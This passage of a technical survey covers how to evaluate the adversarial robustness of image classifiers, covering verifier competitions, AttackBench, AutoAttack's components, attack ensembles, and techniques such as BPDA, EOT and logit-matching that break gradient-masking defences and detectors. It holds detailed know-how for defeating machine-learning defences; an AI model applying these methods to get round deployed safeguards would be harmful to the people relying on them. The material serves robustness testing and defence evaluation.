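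The 2026 competition provides better evidence on this. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won. The organisers also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program that uses only PGD to look for adversarial examples. The table compares both programs with the runner-up, Vibecheck, on five sets of image-sized problems.

| Test set | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PGD baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
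| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, small networks | 180 | 127 | 127 | 126 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 39 | 0 |

(Each of the last three columns counts the problems for which the program found an adversarial example.)

On the first four sets, PGD missed at most five of the 210 adversarial examples that the better of the two leading programs found. On SoundnessBench, it missed every example that the better program found. SoundnessBench deliberately hides adversarial examples where PGD would struggle to find them, so this result does not show how PGD typically performs. The same team created SoundnessBench and α,β-CROWN, which may have helped α,β-CROWN, but Vibecheck comes from a different team and found 39 examples. The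 results do not show which component of each program found an example, so branch and bound may not have found them all.

Results on the first four sets may also overstate how well PGD performs. The leading programs left 22 to 42 problems undecided in each of the two residual-network sets, and some of those problems could have adversarial examples that no program found.

A set of 200 problems on two small vision transformers provides a stricter check. It includes only CIFAR-10 images for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found no adversarial example at a budget of 1/255, and which a simple verifier could not settle. No program found an adversarial example for any of them, and α,β-CROWN proved that 123 had none within the budget, so PGD had not missed any for those images.

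### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

When a network is too large to solve exactly for every image, an evaluator can bound its robust accuracy by running both a verifier and an attack. The share of images that the verifier proves robust is a lower bound, and the accuracy that remains under the attack is an upper bound.

The lower bound holds even if the verifier uses approximations. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) encloses all the outputs that an allowed change could produce in a larger convex set. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, no allowed change does. If some point does, the image may still be robust, because that point may be one that no allowed change can produce.

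One of the tightest brackets on robust accuracy is for an MNIST classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. A verifier proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The attacks therefore overestimate its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Brackets for larger networks can be much wider. Ladner and colleagues describe six convolutional networks, all trained with a method that makes proofs easier. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The upper end of each bracket below counts both the images α,β-CROWN proved robust and those on which it ran out of time.

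| Dataset and budget | Network | No attack | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
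| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher proven accuracy, but its bracket lies inside the wide network's, so these results cannot establish which network is more robust. At 8/255, the two brackets also overlap slightly, though each is less than 1.4 points wide.

When an attack's radius is much larger than the radius a verifier can prove, either one could be far from the true value. On small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best ℓ∞ radius approximate verifiers could prove was less than half the true one. The Carlini–Wagner attack's average error is much smaller, at about 13%. For networks not trained to be verifiable, the attack's radius is therefore probably closer to the true one than an approximate verifier's.

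Narrow brackets also come with lower accuracy. The networks above classify only about 57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for a budget of 8/255. The Mądry model classifies 87% correctly and still classifies about 44% correctly under attack, which is higher than the upper end of either bracket at that budget.

The lower bound is harder to check than the upper bound because a verifier usually returns only its verdict. Verifiers are complicated and can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, although this count includes missing counterexamples. ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer problems were robust, and nobody found a counterexample, but it had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that others can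 check.

### Why gradient steps succeed on random networks

Theory partly explains why such simple attacks work. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is smaller than the one before. It proves that for most such networks and most inputs x, an adversarial example exists at an ℓ2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it.

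Bubeck and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \, \psi(w_i \cdot x)$$

where the weights are random, ψ is the activation function and the sign of f gives the predicted class. The theorem covers smooth activation functions and, for networks with enough hidden neurons, ReLU. In both cases, the number of neurons must grow more slowly than exponentially with d.

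Intuitively, if the input has length √d and the weights have the usual scaling, the output and its gradient both typically have size around 1. A step of length about 1 against the gradient should then be enough to change the sign of the output, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant along the way. It does in high dimensions, because such a step barely changes the input to each hidden neuron. For d = 3,072, a step of length 1 is less than 2% of the length of the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of activation functions.

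Adversarial training appears to remove many of the nearby adversarial examples that random networks have. For a CIFAR-10 image whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is 0.5, which is also the usual ℓ2 budget. At that budget, the ℓ2-trained model in Liang and colleagues' tests kept about 81% accuracy against many-step attacks. The comparison with random networks is rough because the theorems leave out constant factors.

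The theorems also guarantee only that a gradient step finds some adversarial example on a typical input. The step may not find the nearest one, and it may fail on the few inputs whose only adversarial examples lie close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues found most of PGD's misses on inputs of this kind.

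## Which attacks find the most at equal cost, and why combine them?

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they rarely run the comparison in the same way. Cinà and colleagues point out that papers attack different models, and that many use someone else's reimplementation of a rival attack, which may be weaker than the original. They also note that some papers report the success rate at one budget and others the median perturbation size, so readers can't compare the results directly.

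The amount of computation also differs between papers, and counting forward and backward passes through the network is a fairer way to match it than counting iterations. A plain PGD iteration takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attack with five restarts takes five times as many passes as a single run with the same number of iterations, and the Carlini–Wagner attack repeats its whole run for each penalty constant.

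### A common test for 102 implementations

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The implementations come from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Each runs with its default settings and can use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

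AttackBench enforces the limit without editing the attacks by wrapping each model in code that counts passes. Once the limit for an image is reached, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial example found during the run, because some implementations return only their final image.

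Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD have to split the 2,000 passes among ten values of ε, so each value gets about 200 passes, or 100 iterations. The benchmark doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until both have occurred, then continues with a binary search.

AttackBench then computes an optimality score. Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation that an attack found for image x, d\*(x) the smallest that any tested attack found, and ε₀ the largest d\*(x) over all images. Cinà and colleagues define the score using areas under curves of robust accuracy, which works out to

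$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\sum_x \max(\varepsilon_0 - d(x),\, 0)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d^*(x)\big)}$$

where the sums cover the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Here is an example with three images and two attacks:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

ε₀ is 0.08, so the denominator is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.10. Attack A's total is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.09, for a score of 90%. Attack B's is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08, for a score of 80%.

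The score compares an attack with the best result in the test, not with the true robustness radius. If a new attack found perturbations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, the scores of A and B would drop to 62.5% and 50%, although neither attack had changed. So an attack that scores 98% isn't necessarily within 2% of the optimum.

One unusually robust image can also raise every score. Suppose the test included a fourth image for which A and B both needed a perturbation of 0.50. That would make ε₀ 0.50 and raise the scores to about 99% for A and 97% for B. Attacks with similarly high scores can therefore differ considerably on individual images.

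### The leaders for each norm

The table gives the two highest scores for each norm, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Norm | Leader | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | ℓ1-APGD | 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | APGD, untargeted | 97.5% |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. On ImageNet, σ-zero and DDN again came first for ℓ0 and ℓ2, and targeted APGD led for ℓ∞ with 99.2%. For ℓ1, APGD moved slightly ahead of PDPGD, with 98.0% against 97.3%, but took about three times as long. APGD's results are impressive because it was designed for a fixed budget and had only about 100 iterations at each value of ε.

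Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few use momentum or the Adam optimiser. The winners share these features, but Cinà and colleagues did not test the effect of removing one. Iterative FGSM, which dates from 2016, came third for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with 94.6%, so a simple method with enough steps isn't far behind.

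The averages also hide large differences between models. Here are the ℓ2 scores of four attacks on each CIFAR-10 model:

| CIFAR-10 model | DDN | APGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained for provable robustness | 88.7% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Stutz and colleagues, adversarially trained | 97.9% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 96.8% |
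| Xiao and colleagues, with uninformative gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 37.6% | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

DDN and APGD tie on average, but each is clearly better than the other on one model. ALMA beats both on two models and does badly on two others. FAB scores at least 84% on four models and almost zero on the fifth.

Even the high APGD score on the Xiao model should be read with caution. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, and an attack that doesn't use gradients does much better on this model, as described below. The best perturbations AttackBench found may therefore be much larger than necessary.

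### The same attack in different code

For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. On the Wang model, the scores were 97% and 3%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART. If one run takes 200 passes, five take 1,000, which uses up the allowance after two values of ε. The ART version therefore stopped before trying smaller values. Five starts is a poor default for a test with a strict limit on passes, but it might do little harm in an evaluation that allows more computation.

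On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 39.1% for ℓ∞ and 36.2% for ℓ2, while the version in the library AdvLib scored 97% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Croce and Hein attacked a robust ImageNet model with an ℓ∞ budget, APGD left 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with untargeted DLR. The original code also scored 97.5% for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Some other difference in the code or in how it interacts with the benchmark probably contributed.

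Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use more backward passes than they need. To find the gradient of the difference between two logits, they run a separate backward pass for each logit, although subtracting the logits first would require only one pass in total.

Other implementations stop almost immediately or crash. In the tests that processed many images at once, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its recorded success rate against the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, presumably from images the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time, the same code was among the best, with a score of about 98.5%. They also found versions of DeepFool, FMN and another attack that crash on certain inputs.

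A faulty attack makes the defences tested with it look more robust than they are, and the new attacks compared with it look better than they are. Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn on the project's website that such errors may have inflated published results. An evaluator can catch the worst of them by checking that the attack reaches 100% success when the perturbation budget is very large, since it can then replace any image with one from another class.

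### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, guards against the failure of any single attack by combining four. The evaluator sets nothing except the norm and the budget, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts:

- **APGD with cross-entropy:** one run of 100 iterations.
- **APGD with the targeted DLR loss:** 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB:** 100 iterations for each of the same nine classes. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits the budget.
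- **Square Attack:** up to 5,000 random trials, using only the model's output scores.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search. For an ℓ∞ budget, each trial picks a random square region of the image and shifts each colour channel in it up or down by the full budget. The attack keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's margin over the others. The squares start large and shrink as the search continues.

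Square Attack needs no gradient, so it can work on models whose gradients are useless. Suppose a model's score for the correct class stays at 2.0 as a region of the image gets brighter, then drops abruptly to 1.5. The gradient is zero on both sides of the drop, so PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack can detect the drop because it compares the scores before and after a large change.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

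The new figures changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8/255, the one with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and dropped to 17th place. Seven models with higher published figures than the Mądry model finished below it. Without a common test, researchers could easily have built on these defences, believing they were improvements.

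The next table shows how each attack in AutoAttack performed alone on the 49 models. The last column gives the largest gap on any one model between the robust accuracy under that attack and under the best attack.

| Part | Models where it beat the published evaluation | Worst gap to the best part |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
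| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | about 70 points |

Targeted DLR is by far the most dependable part of the ensemble. On 13 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, it came within 0.03 percentage points of the full ensemble, or three images in 10,000. The other three parts therefore add almost nothing for ordinary adversarially trained models.

### Why a weak attack can still help

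An attack's value to an ensemble depends on the images where it succeeds and the other attacks fail. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 6, attack B on images 1 to 5, and attack C only on image 7. Adding C to A lowers the robust accuracy from 40% to 30%, while adding B leaves it at 40%, even though B is much stronger than C on its own.

The Xiao model shows this on a larger scale. It classifies 79.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a budget of 0.031, the four parts of AutoAttack left these accuracies:

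| APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack was the strongest attack here, although it is the weakest on most of the other CIFAR-10 models. The gradient attacks still succeeded on about 2% of the test set where Square Attack failed.

Square Attack was also the best component on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for best on the ninth. It reduced the accuracy of a model by Jang and colleagues to 88.00%, compared with 93.56% for targeted DLR.

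Two attacks can also complement each other when they are about equally strong. On a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 33.61% under targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB, and 29.35% under the ensemble. A single attack with more steps might have found some of the same examples, so the gain from combining attacks depends on how else the evaluator could have used the computation.

### Choosing a team for a fixed cost

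Scionis and colleagues divide a limited number of passes among attacks. They choose from seven minimum-norm attacks, all of which can target a chosen wrong class and five of which can also use random restarts. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the optimality score most per extra pass.

Suppose attack A with 100 passes scores 90%. Extending it to 1,000 passes would raise the score to 93%, a gain of 3 points for 900 more passes. Adding attack B with 100 passes instead would raise it to 94%, a gain of 4 points for 100 more. The algorithm therefore adds B first and may extend A later.

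The algorithm never chose DDN, although it was in the pool and led AttackBench for ℓ2. The ℓ2 team uses ALMA, APGD_min and PDGD, a close relative of PDPGD. In the ℓ1 team, the basic run of FMN gets only 100 of the 12,000 passes, because more passes rarely improved the team's result. The two studies used different models and code, but leaving out DDN fits the idea that a team needs attacks that fail on different images.

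Scionis and colleagues built the teams on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the 12,000-pass teams with AutoAttack at the standard budgets. The cost column gives AutoAttack's average passes per image, which varied by model.

| Norm | Models where the team did at least as well | Team's average robust accuracy | AutoAttack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
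| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds on it, so the amount of computation it needs varies. A model with no robustness takes about 200 passes per image. Judging by the averages for robust models, an image on which every attack fails takes more than 9,000.

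The teams are clearly better for ℓ2. With 4,000 passes, the team matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, while AutoAttack used more than 4,000 passes on the eight CIFAR-10 models other than one with little ℓ2 robustness. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack uses fewer passes and is slightly stronger at the standard perturbation budget, but the team's results cover every budget.

Running the passes in stages can also save computation. If a new model already seems less robust after 4,000 passes than an established model does after 12,000, testing can stop, because more passes can only lower the new model's measured robustness. In one comparison, Scionis and colleagues could reject a model at every ℓ∞ budget after a third of the passes.

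Their pool has no gradient-free attack, and they acknowledge that this makes the teams unreliable for testing defences that hide or distort gradients. An evaluator could add Square Attack to cover some of those cases.

### The limits of a fixed test

AutoAttack remained the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* calls it the standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

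A fixed test makes results comparable, but researchers can overfit to it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. This favours versions that are more robust, but also versions whose adversarial examples AutoAttack happens to miss more often. The team can overfit this way without intending to cheat, just as repeated use of one test set can inflate ordinary accuracy.

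RobustBench tries to limit the problem by accepting results from adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. It aims to list the best known robust accuracy for each model and treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects signs that its result may be too high. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

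The fixed settings can also be too weak. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 trials and ten restarts on the Xiao model, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack's standard result of 18.50% was probably about 10 points too high. Models with random components need changes to the attack. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left FAB out of most tests, because its images barely cross the decision boundary.

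Some researchers run a reduced version to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. Part of this gap may come from the choice of images, since using a random quarter of the test set can easily shift a model's accuracy by almost a point. Models in the same paper can still be compared with each other, but a difference of half a point from a leaderboard entry means little.

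### Automatic selection and design

An algorithm can choose the attacks for each model, as an alternative to a fixed ensemble. Composite Adversarial Attacks (2021) searches for a sequence of attacks in which each one starts from the previous one's result. Scionis and colleagues describe two other approaches: Adaptive AutoAttack, which tunes its attacks' settings automatically, and AutoAE, which uses a greedy algorithm to divide iterations among attacks for a single budget.

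Such methods can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses, but they make comparisons harder. If the search works better on one model than on another, part of the difference in robust accuracy comes from the search. Reporting the total computation, including the search, would at least show how much effort went into each result.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies automated search to attacks on agents that play video games or control simulated robots using a learned model of their environment. Evaluating one attack means running the agent through whole episodes, so trying every setting would take too long. The search covers both APGD losses, FAB, Square Attack and an attack designed for these agents, along with their budgets, steps and restarts.

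The method starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. It tests a batch of settings in short trials, repeats the promising ones with more episodes, and uses the results to choose the next batch. If a share p of the proposed settings is effective, a batch of b contains at least one effective setting with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b. With batches of ten, raising p from 5% to 10% increases that probability from 40% to 65%.

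On Atari games, WMAttack caused a normalised reward loss of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for the comparison method. On simulated control tasks, the losses were 0.682 and 0.319. However, the search can change the perturbation budget, and the score it maximises doesn't penalise a larger one, so part of the improvement could come from bigger perturbations. A comparison at a fixed budget would show how much comes from better attacks.

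Automation now extends to the algorithms themselves, and *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can design attack optimisers that beat hand-made ones.

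## When does a strong solver still miss the adversarial examples?

An attack can maximise its loss well and still fail because the loss, or its gradient, is a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were meant to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not lower the reported robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

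Defence designers then began to use adaptive attacks, which are built with full knowledge of a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen recent defences they selected, using only known techniques.

In such cases, a better solver for the same problem often doesn't help. The attacker has to change the problem, and the right change depends on whether the cause of the failure is a step without a usable derivative, randomness, a jagged loss surface, or an objective that ignores part of the defence.

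### Steps without a usable derivative

Some defences alter the image before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Pixels of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0.50, so the derivative is zero and PGD never moves, even though raising the pixel to 0.63 would change the network's input to 0.75.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues, keeps the rounding when it computes the model's output but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the smooth function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. If the loss rises at a rate of 3 when the network's input is 0.50, BPDA assigns the same rate to the original pixel. This gradient is inexact, so the attack often needs more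 steps. Using the smooth function for the output as well made the attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced that to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. The Mądry model, which uses adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to resist a stronger one.

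A designer can also break the gradient by accident. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step let the attack succeed.

### Randomness

If a model randomly resizes or shifts each image, the gradient changes from one run to the next. Suppose four runs give values of 5, −4, 3 and 0 for the same pixel. An attack that used only the second run would lower the pixel, although the average of 1 favours raising it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average. With t for the random transformation and L for the loss,

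$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(t_i(x))$$

The attack draws new transformations at every step. One defence randomly resized and padded images, and its original evaluation used an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns. That attack overfitted to the set and failed on new patterns.

The table shows four of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. The budget is 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, except for the image transformations, which have a small ℓ2 budget.

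| Defence | Remedy | Accuracy reported by designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding images from clean patches | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

An attack on a randomised model might succeed only by luck. Athalye and colleagues tested random resizing by counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs, and accuracy was still 0%. But luck can be enough for a real attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised digit classifier that misclassified even unaltered images with a probability of 5% to 10%. At 5%, an attacker who submitted the same image 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one mistake.

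Many evaluations combine EOT and BPDA. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a system that finds defective products by measuring how far each part of a photograph is from its nearest match in a few normal examples. The nearest match can change abruptly, so they trained a small network to predict the distance and took gradients through that network. On one dataset, the attack reduced the system's AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8%. AUROC is the probability that the system ranks a random defective image above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

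They then added a defence that randomly shifts the image and cleans up its features. AUROC was 76.2% under the ordinary attack and 67.1% under an adaptive one with EOT and BPDA. They conclude that this rules out masked gradients. On a second dataset, however, the adaptive attack was slightly weaker, with an AUROC of 62.5% compared with 61.8% under the ordinary attack. An attack that uses more information about the defence should not do worse, so its gradients were probably still poor.

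### A jagged loss surface

Xiao and colleagues deliberately made their network discontinuous, and it was the exception in several of the AutoAttack results. Its activation function, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) become (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, they become (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0) instead. That jump can cause further jumps in later layers.

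Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit along a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the gap jumped repeatedly to new levels and stayed roughly constant between jumps. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the jumps.

This explains why targeted APGD left the Xiao model with 32.34% accuracy in the AutoAttack tests, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left only 20.44%. Targeted APGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11.9% of the test images. A white-box attacker can also run Square Attack, so a good white-box attack should leave accuracy no higher than Square Attack does. This holds for the Mądry model, which kept 44.28% accuracy under targeted APGD and 53.10% under Square Attack.

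Croce and Hein attribute APGD's failure to the discontinuities but do not explain why FAB found no adversarial examples. FAB uses the gradient to estimate the direction and distance of the boundary, and the discontinuities make both estimates unreliable. APGD takes large early steps, so it tests widely separated points in the ball and can find some adversarial examples by chance.

If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack missed some adversarial examples, but the model may still be robust. For example, an MNIST classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% kept 94.88% accuracy under targeted APGD, a gradient attack, and 93.97% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

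To break k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider region. Suppose the loss is 1.0 when a pixel's change is below 0.01 and 1.5 when it is above. The gradient at 0 is zero, but comparing the loss at −0.03 and 0.03 shows a rise of 0.5 over a distance of 0.06, which is a slope of about 8. Their attack used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate each gradient and took 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. (They describe the method as finite differences of this kind, but their printed formula averages gradients, which would miss the jumps, so it is unclear exactly what they ran.)

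Xiao and colleagues reported that, with a budget of 8/255, a network with ordinary training kept 13.1% accuracy and one with adversarial training kept 50.0%. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%. The AutoAttack test used a different architecture, but these results suggest that its combined figure of 18.50% was far too high. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

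### An objective that ignores part of the defence

Even with good gradients, an attack can fail because it pursues the wrong goal. Roth and colleagues designed a detector that rejects suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks on average:

$$\text{drop}_i = (z_y - z_i)(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(z_y - z_i)(x+\delta)\big]$$

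Here y is the predicted class, i is another class and δ is the noise. The detector rejects the image if any drop exceeds a threshold. Roth and colleagues expected noise to affect adversarial examples more than ordinary images.

The following invented numbers show why standard attacks fail against a threshold of 2:

| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
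| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| PGD result | 30 | 10 | 20 | reject |
| Carlini–Wagner result | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | reject |
| Image built to resemble an ordinary one | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model is wrong, which makes the wrong class's lead abnormally large. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where a little noise can reverse the answer. Roth and colleagues also tried PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise. This makes the mistake more stable, but the lead is still abnormally large.

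Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched within the budget for a perturbed image x′ with the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of its images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. Adding EOT to the logit-matching objective reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. The solver was still PGD, so the improvement came from the objective.

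Tramèr and colleagues expect this attack to work poorly if the detector protects an adversarially trained classifier, because matching the logits of another class is hard on such models.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from thirteen case studies that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken every defence. It was published before AI agents could write and test attack code. *Claudini* has since shown that agents can design better attack optimisers. Finding the neglected part of a defence is a different task, but it also consists largely of reading code, forming a hypothesis and running experiments, so the 2020 conclusion now looks doubtful.

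### Checking whether the attack failed

An evaluator can detect many of these failures without knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, which suggest the following tests:

- **Use a huge budget.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which allows any change, accuracy must fall to 0%. Even at 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey. The model gives one answer for grey, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.
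- **Increase the budget gradually.** A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so the success rate should never fall, and it should rise substantially over a wide range.
- **Run more iterations.** An attack that keeps its best image cannot become weaker by continuing. One-step attacks should also not beat iterative ones.
- **Try attacks without gradients.** If random sampling, Square Attack or images made on another model succeed where the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack needs work.

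Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such advice into six automatic checks, each with a suggested remedy:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
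| Silent success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
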